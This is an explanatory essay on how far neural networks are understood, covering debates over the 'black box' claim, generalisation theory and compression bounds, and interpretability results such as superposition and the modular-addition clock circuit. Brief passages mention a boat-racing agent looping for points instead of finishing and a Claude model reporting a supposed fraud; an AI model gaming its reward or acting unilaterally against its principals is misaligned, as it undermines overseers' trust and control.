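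*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of treating "it is only matrix multiplication" as an answer to questions about causes inside a model. Gyges similarly calls the phrase "just statistics" correct but misleading. Rivers are just water, he says, but he learns almost nothing about any given river from knowing that.

Zakai takes another example from physics. Two colliding billiard balls are easy to understand, and in one sense so is a box containing a vast number of them. But physicists learned a great deal from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large collections of particles behave. A single gas molecule has a speed but no temperature, because temperature is a property of the collection. People who knew the rules of collision still had to discover how temperature is related to the speeds of the molecules.

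The comparison with gases shows that knowing the parts can leave a good deal to discover, but it doesn't guarantee that networks have an equally tidy theory. Averages lose little that matters about a gas because molecules of one kind are interchangeable, but a network's weights are not, and the differences between them are the result of training. Gyges warns that a bulk summary of what happens in a network is usually either uninformative or still too long to take in.

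### Whether only the data is unknown

In another passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues accept that we don't understand one thing, the data that the model holds in compressed form. They compare networks to databases. A library can keep its documents on paper or in a searchable file, and either way the documents are what is interesting to study. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* also attributes what is new in the field to data. Datasets grew from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million in ImageNet in 2018, and to nearly all the human data on the internet by 2025.

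One reader on an Italian mailing list objected that anyone can quickly repeat a database search, but nobody can repeat at home the immense number of operations that produce a giant network. The reader proposed calling such networks comprehensible but not reproducible. This objection is mainly about computing power. A company with enough computers can rerun its own model as often as it likes without getting any closer to an explanation.

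Zakai objects that data does not determine how a network compresses it. Larger networks often play better chess than smaller ones after training on the same games. He borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang, who imagined a file of a million worked sums. The best way to shrink the file would be to discover the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would also solve sums that were never in the file. Scoring a chess position by counting 3 for a knight and 5 for a rook is also compression, but it is crude because boards with the same pieces get the same score wherever the pieces stand.

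He also imagines a database of chess positions and their outcomes. Its developer secretly programs it to try every line of play two moves deep when a position isn't in the data. The program reports a win if every line leads to victory for the same player, and a draw otherwise. A user can't tell whether an answer came from the records or the search. Reading the records would not reveal the search, so anyone who wanted to understand the answers would also have to study the program.

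If "compressed data" includes the method of compression, the two sides may be describing the same gap in different words, as Zakai believes. But the preprint's stronger claim, that networks "can only but provide correlations", could turn out to be false. Zakai gave a language model a scene from a fantasy novel about a man called Crevyzik, a name that presumably neither he nor the model had seen anywhere else, and the model described the scene correctly. One explanation is that the model identifies which words are names and treats them as interchangeable, like variable names in algebra. Some evidence supports grammatical processing of this kind, but researchers still argue about it, and a good answer alone isn't enough to tell which method produced it.

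### A white box with unfamiliar contents

The claim that there is no black box is older than the preprint. Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, made it in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Hill was responding to Matt Welsh, who had written there in January 2023 that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work".

Hill's example is a network that recognises dogs. People are puzzled when they look inside it and find no units that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur. Hill asks why they expected to find any. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and it would be astonishing if those turned up in a network. People may not even know which features they use themselves. They may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head while believing they go by the fur. Hill concludes that deep learning is a "number-crunching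 white box" whose results do not fit our familiar concepts.

This warning is useful, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* raises a related one, that researchers who test their methods on simple, hand-picked examples may end up with methods that find only the explanations they already expected. But an explanation doesn't have to use familiar concepts. No everyday word describes what h2 does, yet one sentence is enough to explain it. If a dog recogniser depends on features that have no names, researchers can describe and name them. Until somebody does, the network is a white box only in the sense that its numbers are visible.

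Experiments can also test whether networks share our concepts. Researchers have found that some internal quantities in chess networks correspond well to things human players look for, such as whether a player can capture the queen.

### The "mysterious creature"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used much stronger language in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), an essay he first gave as a speech at a conference in Berkeley. He compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, he warns, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

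Clark describes AI systems as grown rather than made, and reports that newer models sometimes act as though they are aware that they are tools. He takes this as a symptom of something very complex inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict. In a preamble he adds that his argument does not depend on whether the systems are sentient, since they may only be acting like a person. His description fits a fairly modest sense of "mysterious", in which nobody has yet found a usable account of these systems. He does not claim that nobody ever could.

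"Creature" is a stronger claim, and the essay gives less support for it. Clark's contrast leaves out machines that are neither simple nor predictable, although he describes one himself. In 2016 he and Amodei wrote about a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat kept circling through the same high-score barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire. The researchers knew that the program's goal was a high score, but its strategy surprised them. Once they had watched it, they could explain it in a sentence. So a system can be unpredictable without being hard to explain, and neither property makes it a creature.

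Clark also writes that an "increasingly self-aware" system will surely come to think about how it might want to be designed. This prediction seems to depend on what the self-awareness consists of, despite the preamble.

Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, objects in general to describing AI as a creature. Responding to someone who had compared a language model to a baby that becomes conscious, he points out that a trained model is static and carries out a fixed sequence of calculations. His point corrects the idea that a model keeps experimenting and growing as it talks, but it does not explain what the model does, because nobody may be able to explain even a fixed calculation.

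The political response to Clark was mostly about motives. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes David Sacks, the White House AI czar, who accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or trying to get rules that favour it. *New AI battle* (Axios, 2025) treats the exchange as part of a wider fight over AI regulation. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) calls the accusation a convenient line for people who want AI to advance faster, so both sides had interests at stake.

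Guest and colleagues make a similar accusation when they write that mystification sells AI, and in some cases they may be right. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* analyses a story Anthropic published about its model Claude Opus 4 reporting a supposed fraud. Readers may imagine that something inside the black box made the model choose right over wrong, and so credit it with a conscience when they only lack an explanation for what it did.

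But a speaker's motive doesn't show whether the gap exists, and people with no reason to advertise AI also describe it. Rudin, for example, treats it as a reason not to use such models for high-stakes decisions.

### The dispute without the word "understand"

Restating the disagreement without the word "understanding" shows how much of it is verbal. Engineers can write down a network's equations and its training objective. For most of the moves a large chess network makes, nobody can list the steps that led to them in terms a player could use. Zakai accepts the first statement, and nothing in Guest and colleagues' argument requires them to deny the second. Whether knowing the equations and the objective counts as "understanding" is largely a question about the word. Zakai does not call Guest and colleagues' definition wrong, only one of several that scientists use.

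The word "mechanism" causes the same trouble. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism performs a function because of its parts, what those parts do and how they are organised. The engineers already know the mechanism if the parts are single units, but somebody still has to find the parts if they are groups of units that work together on a job, such as tracking which pieces are under attack.

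The definition of understanding matters in practice. The equations are enough for someone who only wants to know whether a network works by magic, but someone who has bet money against the network needs to know more. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that deep scientific understanding requires successful prediction but also more than that, and that interpreting networks with billions of parameters is an unsolved problem. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* suggests making the word "understanding" more precise by accepting an account of a network only if further experiments show that it is correct. By that standard, someone who claims to know how a chess network works should be able to construct a position in which it will blunder.

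Other parts of the dispute are factual, however people define their terms. Many units together can do things that one unit cannot. Whether networks only store data and report correlations is still an open question, because nobody has proved that training is limited to such methods or that it goes beyond them in any particular chatbot. Marr's scheme also doesn't imply that every network has one short algorithm that researchers could find. In experiments on very small networks, researchers found several different algorithms that fitted the same network equally well.

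## How far it is understood why training works

In 2016 it was already hard to tell whether a trained network had found rules or only stored its examples, and an experiment that year sharpened the question. Statisticians had long warned against models with too many adjustable numbers. A straight line has two, so it can pass through any two points, and a curve with ten can pass through any ten. That perfect fit is no evidence that the curve will predict an eleventh correctly. Large networks often have many more weights than training examples, so by this reasoning they should have failed on new data, but in practice they generalised well.

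### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) retrained networks that were good at recognising images, using the same images with random labels, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. Nothing in the pictures predicted the labels, so the networks could fit them only by memorising the label for each image.

The researchers kept the architecture and the training settings the same. They trained a small version of a network design called Inception, with 1,649,402 weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

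| Data | Correct on training images | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.1% of ImageNet images right, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that carried over to new images. Yet fitting those labels took at most a few times as long as fitting the true ones, and networks could also fit images made of random pixels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the networks fitted them as perfectly as the right ones, and the error on test images rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

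These results ruled out a family of explanations. Learning theorists had tried to explain generalisation by measuring the richness of the class of models that an architecture can produce with different weights. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well the class can fit random labels. Another, the VC dimension, is the largest number of suitably placed points that the class can fit under every possible two-way labelling. Both depend on the architecture, which was the same in the two CIFAR-10 runs, but one network got 86% of new images right and the other did no better than chance. The richness of the class therefore can't explain the difference.

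Zhang and colleagues also proved that even a very small network can memorise. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs for n examples with d input numbers each. They cropped each CIFAR-10 image to 2,352 numbers, so 102,352 weights would be enough for all 50,000 images. The small Inception network had about sixteen times as many.

Another candidate explanation was regularisation, which means adding something to training to discourage overfitting. Weight decay, for example, keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Regularisation did help the ImageNet network, which got 77.84% of test images right with it and 59.80% without. But 59.80% is still about 600 times better than guessing, so regularisation can't be the main reason the network generalised. The researchers concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous models are simple.

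### Preferring simple solutions without forbidding others

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that suitable measures had existed for decades. He argues that three findings researchers often call mysterious also occur in much simpler models, where they are easy to understand. The findings are that networks with more weights than examples can generalise, that networks that can fit pure noise still do well on real data ("benign overfitting"), and that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a network grows ("double descent"). He does not claim that deep learning is fully understood.

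His main idea is the soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is anything that leads a learning method to one solution rather than another when both fit the data. A hard bias rules some solutions out, for example by allowing only straight lines, while a soft bias allows every solution but penalizes complicated ones more heavily.

Suppose that a model can be any curve of the form y = w0 + w1·x + w2·x² + w3·x³. Training must fit the data exactly while minimizing the penalty w0² + 10·w1² + 100·w2² + 1,000·w3², which weights higher powers of x more heavily. The data are the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x fits them with a penalty of 10, and y = x³ also fits them, with a penalty of 1,000. The curve with the lowest penalty, about 9.9, is y = 0.99x + 0.01x³, which is almost the line. At x = 2 it gives 2.06, whereas y = x³ gives 8.

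Adding a fourth point, (2, 8), leaves y = x³ as the only curve of this form that passes through all four, so training arrives at it despite the penalty. A model limited to straight lines could not have fitted the fourth point as well.

Wilson used a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty of this kind. It described both simple and complicated data reasonably well, and it could also pass through pure noise. In another test, on three problems, he compared a polynomial with powers up to 2, one with powers up to 15, and one with powers up to 15 and the penalty. The penalised one did as well as the others or better, however many training points there were. He also used a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, to repeat the experiment with partly wrong CIFAR-10 labels. The Gaussian process fitted every wrong label too, and its accuracy on new images declined gradually as the number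 of wrong labels grew.

He thinks experts could have expected this sooner. A standard 2006 textbook recommended polynomials of intermediate size, advice he attributes to a penalty that treated all powers alike. Zhang and colleagues had noticed something similar. They fitted every training label in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by solving one large system of linear equations, and the resulting model still got only 1.2% of new digits wrong.

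Double descent looks stranger, because adding weights first causes overfitting and then removes it. Wilson traces the finding back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model whose inputs are noisy copies of the target. A version with one input and one training example shows how the overfitting arises. The target is 1, but noise has reduced the input to 0.1, so only a weight of 10 fits. On a new example with the same target and an input of 1.5, the model predicts 15.

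The model then gets a second input, 1.2 on the training example and 0.9 on the new one. Many pairs of weights now fit the training example. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest pair, about 0.07 and 0.83, which predicts 0.85 for the new example. A model with just enough weights to fit the data does worst, because the data then determine the weights, however extreme they are. With more weights, a preference for small ones can affect which solution training finds.

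### A guarantee that depends on file size

Curves and linear models show that flexible models can generalise, but not that a particular large network will. For that, Wilson relies on theorems whose simplest version is the countable hypothesis bound:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here h is a hypothesis, which for a network means the rule it computes with one particular setting of its weights. R̂(h) is the rule's average error on n training examples, and R(h) is its expected error on new examples from the same source. Δ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 if each answer counts as either right or wrong. P(h) is the share given to the rule before anyone looks at the data, and the shares of all possible rules add up to no more than 1. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the logarithms are natural.

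The proof starts with a single rule fixed in advance. The chance that its error on n random examples falls short of its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Pollsters rely on the same kind of result. But training chooses the rule after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every rule at once. The proof therefore divides up the permitted chance of failure, δ, and gives each rule h the portion P(h)·δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to P(h)·δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula, so rules with larger shares get tighter guarantees.

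Wilson gives larger shares to rules with shorter descriptions. If a computer can store a rule in a file of C bits, log 1/P(h) is about 0.693 × C, plus a small correction. For a network that compresses to 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, and is trained on ten million examples, with δ = 0.05, log 1/P(h) is about 554,500 and log 1/δ is about 3. The gap between training error and true error is then at most √(554,503 / 20,000,000), or about 0.17, a calculation that doesn't use the number of weights. If the network gets 2% of its training examples wrong, it should get no more than about 19% of new ones wrong.

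Random labels give a very different result. There are 10ⁿ equally likely ways to assign ten classes to n examples, so a rule that reproduces one of them typically needs at least n × log 10 nats of information, however well it is compressed. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) For ten million examples, this is about 4.2 megabytes. The gap allowed by the bound is then about √(log 10 / 2), or 1.07, for any n. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should for a memorised list.

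The formula's usefulness depends on how far the network can be compressed. At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network would fill 6.6 megabytes, and with 50,000 training images the formula would allow a useless gap of about 19. But researchers have compressed real networks far enough to get informative results. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who used bounds from the same family to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights gets no more than 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. He also cites work from 2017 in which the bound was informative for a network trained on real digits but not for one trained on noise.

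The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so a hospital that buys a different kind of scanner can't rely on it. Somebody also has to train the network, compress it and measure the compressed file's size before they can use the formula. The formula doesn't explain why training produced a compressible network.

### Why training finds compressible networks

Wilson suggests that compressible solutions are the most common ones. In some regions of the space of possible weights, the loss is flat, so the weights can change a little without making it worse and can be stored with less precision. A number between 0 and 1 takes about 20 bits to store to six decimal places but only about 7 to store to two. As a network grows, flat regions take up a larger part of the space, and training is more likely to end in one. In measurements he cites, larger networks had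 fewer "effective" parameters after training than smaller ones. But he calls it an open question why larger models tend more strongly toward simple solutions.

If good solutions are so common, the method of searching for them should not matter much. Wilson cites researchers who drew weights at random until they found a setting with a low loss. The resulting networks could generalise about as well as ones trained in the ordinary way.

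*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives more of the credit to gradient descent. Each step follows the average of the slopes from all the training examples. If many examples push a weight in the same direction, the pushes add up, while a push from a single example has little effect on the average. The weights therefore change most in ways that help many examples, and such changes are likely to help with new examples too.

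They illustrate this with a linear model that has six inputs and six weights. Each of four training examples has a private input that is zero in the other three, and all four share the sixth input. In each example, the private and shared inputs both equal the target, which is 1 or −1. The weights start at zero. Every example increases the shared weight, but only one increases each private weight, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. The model fits the data when each private weight reaches 0.2 and the shared weight reaches 0.8, since they then add up to 1.

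A fifth example, not used in training, has a target of −1 and its own private input. The model predicts −0.8 for it because of the shared input. In a second dataset the shared input is always 0, so each training example's private weight has to grow to 1, and the prediction for the fifth example is 0. Those memorising weights would also have fitted the first dataset perfectly, but gradient descent found different weights there.

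If somebody drew all six weights at random from a standard bell curve and kept only the sets that fitted the first dataset, the average prediction for the fifth example would also be −0.8. Predictions from individual sets would vary a lot, because the training examples don't constrain the fifth private weight, which gradient descent leaves at zero. So guessing can work, but gradient descent may still improve the result, as Wilson accepts. Nobody could train a large language model by guessing, so it is hard to say how far the comparison extends.

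It is also unclear which kind of simplicity matters. Small weights are an obvious candidate, but Zhang and colleagues found a counterexample in their linear method for MNIST. An extra processing step halved the error on new digits, even though it raised the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) from about 220 to 390.

Besides these gaps, Wilson lists several ways in which deep networks do differ from most other methods:

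- They learn their own measure of similarity. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network that estimates the angle learns to represent them similarly. It can then estimate angles far from any in its training data. Wilson says it isn't entirely clear why networks are so efficient at this.
- They carry over to unfamiliar tasks unusually well. Language models trained only to complete text can make competitive forecasts of time series.
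- Separate training runs reach solutions that simple paths connect. Researchers had expected high barriers between them, but the training loss stays close to zero all along the path, although the networks on it give different answers to some new inputs.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a theory that follows the training process itself. They accept that deep learning favours simple functions, and they cite Wilson for it, but they think that researchers still have to find out how the architecture, the data and the training procedure bring this about. They call the theory they have in mind "learning mechanics" and see the beginnings of it in five lines of research:

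- Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep network without ReLUs or other nonlinear functions, for example, picks up the strongest patterns in its data first.
- Networks often become easier to analyse if the number of units in each layer goes to infinity. Depending on how the designer scales the weights, such a network either hardly changes inside during training or develops new features.
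- Researchers have discovered simple laws by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss on new data to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power.
- Theories of training settings tell developers how to adjust the learning rate and similar quantities. With one such theory, they can tune a small network and use nearly the same settings for a large one.
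- Very different networks share some behaviour. Networks trained on different data, or even on images and text, can develop similar internal representations, though the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

The third line includes a law whose basis anyone can check by hand. Çöltekin's one-weight loss, 20w² − 16w + 5, has its lowest point at w = 0.4, and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 40 everywhere. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from 0.4 by 1 − 40η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.04 the factor is −0.6, so a weight starting at 0 moves to 0.64 and then to 0.256, overshooting 0.4 each time but getting closer. With η = 0.06 the factor is −1.4, so the weight moves from 0 to 0.96 and then to −0.384, getting further away with each step. Training is stable only while the curvature is below 2/η.

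A network's sharpness is its largest curvature in any direction at the current weights. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the training examples at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. That is about 100 for a learning rate of 0.02 and about 40 for 0.05. Later work explained why training doesn't break down at this point. Once the weights start bouncing from side to side across a steep valley, the bouncing moves them towards flatter ground. But nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

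Researchers can also only partly explain scaling laws. Because these are power laws, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss by roughly the same factor, as long as nothing else limits the model. If one increase reduces the loss from 4.0 to 3.2, the next should reduce it to about 2.56. Developers get the factor by fitting a curve to earlier measurements, and Simon and colleagues say no theory can yet reliably derive it from the data and the architecture.

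The title of Simon and colleagues' paper forecasts a theory of deep learning, but they admit that understanding is still "primitive" and that theory has little influence on everyday practice. Critics object that researchers have been looking for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks have existed only for a short time, and that experiments on them are cheap and exact because researchers can record every weight and slope. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. The two laws described here give this optimism some support, since researchers measured simple patterns before anyone could fully explain them, but they don't show that the separate results will combine into one theory.

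Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to replace mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. Quantities such as loss and sharpness are too low-level to show what a feature means. But a theory of training could test assumptions that interpretability researchers make, for example that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, or that only a few features matter for any one input. It could also explain how features form. Interpretability research would give theorists findings to explain, as it did when researchers worked out how a small network performs modular addition.

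### Sensitivity and predictability

Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl are less hopeful. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, they compare training to complex natural systems and identify three shared properties. The first is sensitivity to the starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network failed to train with one method of drawing random starting weights but trained successfully with another that differed in only one parameter.

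The second property is feedback. Each weight's next step depends on the current values of all the other weights, and then affects how those weights change. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a usable formula for the paths of individual weights. The third is sensitivity to data. In another experiment, altering a single training image too slightly for anyone to see changed the trained network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Removing any of these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible".

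One of their own examples, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), can be used to test this conclusion. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.530, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996. As with the double pendulum, a tiny error at the start soon ruins the prediction. Yet mathematicians can prove that, from almost any start, the values average 0.5 in the long run and are above 0.75 a third of the time. Weather and climate differ in a similar way. No forecaster can say whether it will rain in Berlin on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January.

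Some features of training are predictable in this sense. Different starting weights lead to different final weights, but the sharpness still settles near 2/η. Stein and Raidl note in a footnote about predators and prey that feedback may rule out a formula for what happens to each animal, but biologists can still write equations for the sizes of the two populations. They end by recommending that researchers look for the right level of detail at which to describe training. Sensitivity and feedback alone therefore don't make training irreducibly opaque. That would follow only if understanding training required following individual weights, and Stein and Raidl define learning opacity more broadly than that.

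The experiment on starting weights is especially weak evidence that deep learning is irreducibly opaque, because theory can partly predict which starting weights will work. Suppose each unit multiplies 10,000 inputs of about size 1 by random weights of about size 1, then adds the results. Because positive and negative terms largely cancel, the sum is around 100. After five such layers, the numbers are around ten billion. With weights of about 0.01, which is 1/√10,000, they stay near 1. Simon and colleagues describe this scaling rule as well known and easy to derive.

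But predicting an average isn't enough for someone who needs to know about a particular case. A theory might correctly predict the average error of the networks trained with and without the altered image, without predicting which 16 answers would change. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that researchers have a complete description of the training process, so someone could find those answers by training both networks and comparing them. But the comparison alone wouldn't explain why the answers changed.

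### What average error leaves open

Developers can use bounds to limit how often a trained network will be wrong, and they can use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss before they train it. But networks with the same loss can work in different ways. The nine-number network counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count when both are. Another network with the same layout does the same task by a different method:

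h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

This network finds the difference between the two inputs and ignores its sign. Both networks are right for all four combinations of on and off, so both have a loss of zero. If each network's nine numbers take up the same space in a file, the bound also gives them the same guarantee. Yet when both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Nobody could use the training data, the loss or the guarantee to tell which output to expect. They would have to try the input or look at the weights.

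A large model leaves far more room for such differences. A chess network's average error doesn't show whether it calculates ahead or relies on memorised positions, and a chatbot's loss curve may not show that fine-tuning has changed its disposition. Simon and colleagues compare the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and place it at a third level, the furthest from learning mechanics.

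## How far a single output can be traced

When a network has only nine numbers, anyone can look at its weights and tell whether it counts its inputs or compares them. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for larger parts. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something, such as a word, an object or a topic. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out part of a computation.

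### Finding features, linking them and changing them

Researchers begin to explain a network by running it on many inputs and noting when each part is active. In the nine-number network, this gives h1 the label "count" and h2 the label "both on".

Next, researchers calculate how much each feature contributed to one particular output by multiplying the feature's activity by its weight into the output. For the input (1,1), h1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and h2 contributes 1 × (−2) = −2, for a total of 0. For the input (1,0), h1 contributes 1 and h2 contributes 0. Once the connections have numbers like these, the labelled features form a circuit.

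The explanation is still a hypothesis. Researchers test it with an intervention. They change one feature by hand, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the output with what the explanation predicts. For example, removing h2 changes only the output for (1,1), as the label "both on" predicts.

An intervention can also show that a feature that looks important does nothing. Suppose the network had a third hidden unit that was active only for (1,1) but had a weight of 0 into the output. Anyone who looked only at activity would give it the same label as h2. But setting its activity to zero would change no output, so the unit can't be part of the explanation.

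### Why single neurons seemed hard to read

Researchers usually call the units of a large network neurons, and single neurons were the obvious place to look for features. But many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also cites a test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of what the neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model, respond to. Only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, got an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

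The best-known hypothesis about the cause is superposition. A model may have to represent more things than it has neurons, so it represents each thing by a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Here is an invented case with two neurons and three things:

| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 1 | 0 |
| A ferry | 0 | 1 |
| Poetry | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for both dice and poetry, so on its own it looks polysemantic, but the two neurons together can distinguish dice, poetry and ferries. They occasionally produce a mistake, because a picture with both dice and a ferry causes the same activity as a page of poetry. If dice and ferries hardly ever appear together, the network gains a third feature with almost no mistakes.

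To undo this mixing, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity as a combination of features from a long list. Its training penalises it for using many features at once. In the example, it could describe the activity (1,1) as "poetry" or as "dice and a ferry". The penalty favours "poetry", which will nearly always be right.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network that the field originally studied. They split some polysemantic neurons into features with more uniform meanings. But cleaner features are not always more useful. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for methods that detect and control concepts in language models.

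### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The most complete explanation so far is for a much smaller network, and it didn't require a sparse autoencoder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind chatbots, on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

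There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers used 30% of them for training. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on pairs it had never seen reached nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump in accuracy grokking.

Addition modulo 12 is familiar from clocks, where five hours after nine is two. A clock hand adds by turning, and the network does something similar with sines and cosines:

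1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πk·a/113, so each unit step moves the hand by k/113 of a full turn. The network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, like five hands that move at different speeds. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles for a and b with school trigonometry. If A and B are the two angles, cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B, and there is a similar rule for the sine.
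3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, it turns the hand back by the angle for c. This gives the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113.
4. It adds up the five cosines for each c and gives the highest score to the c with the largest total.

For 100 + 50, the correct answer is c = 37, so the difference a + b − c is 113. Every hand has then made a whole number of turns, so all five cosines are 1. If all five count equally, their total is 5.

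One frequency would not be enough to single out the right answer, 37. The wrong answer 45 is eight steps away, and at frequency 14 eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, almost back to the start. The cosine for 45 is therefore 0.998, nearly as high as for 37. But the other four hands end up in different places, so the total for 45 is only about 1.4.

Nobody put trigonometry into the network or its training data, so the researchers had to show that the network used it. They first looked for repeating patterns. The weights that represent the input numbers could have used any of 56 frequencies, but only six were noticeably present, and later parts of the network used five of those.

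They then examined the connections from the 512 hidden units to the 113 possible answers. Ten patterns, the sines and cosines at the five frequencies, reproduced these connections with an error below 0.55%. The sines and cosines of the summed angles explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in hidden activity along each pattern. Most hidden units worked with a single frequency.

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, but it did slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. This formula has only five adjustable numbers, yet it explained 95% of the variation in the roughly 1.4 million scores (113 × 113 × 113). It also reduced the loss on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7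 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores it left out seems to have been mostly noise rather than a missing step in the method.

The explanation also clarified how the network learned. Because the researchers knew which frequencies mattered, they could track them from the start of training. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built up the trigonometric method while still failing on new pairs. Later, its accuracy on new pairs improved suddenly while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. From a graph of accuracy alone, the network would have appeared to learn addition all at once.

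Later work showed that networks can learn this task in other ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises a study by Zhong and colleagues, who named the method above the "clock" and found that some networks learn a different one, the "pizza". A single network can also use several methods at once. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks without attention can add without these trigonometric identities. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one word to another. Nanda and colleagues' account is therefore right about the networks they analysed but doesn't hold for every network that can add modulo 113.

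Researchers who looked for the same kind of waves in networks trained on multiplication found nearly all frequencies present, which suggested that these networks used a messier, less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the choice of waves, which suited addition but not multiplication.

The trick is easiest to see modulo 7. The powers of 3, each reduced to its remainder, are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. To multiply 6 by 4, add their exponents. 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth, so the sum is 7. Because the powers repeat every six steps, the seventh power is the same as the first, which is 3. This is correct, since 6 times 4 is 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The network trained on multiplication modulo 113 also adds exponents, which turns multiplication into addition that wraps around like the hours on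 a clock. When the researchers analyzed the network using waves suited to the exponents, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons formed clear groups.

So a network can look unreadable because researchers are measuring it in the wrong terms. But in both cases they could recognise the method from traces of it because mathematicians had studied the task for several centuries. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how to write a poem or answer a question about geography.

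### A two-step question in a production model

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on finding circuits in much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic was selling at the time.

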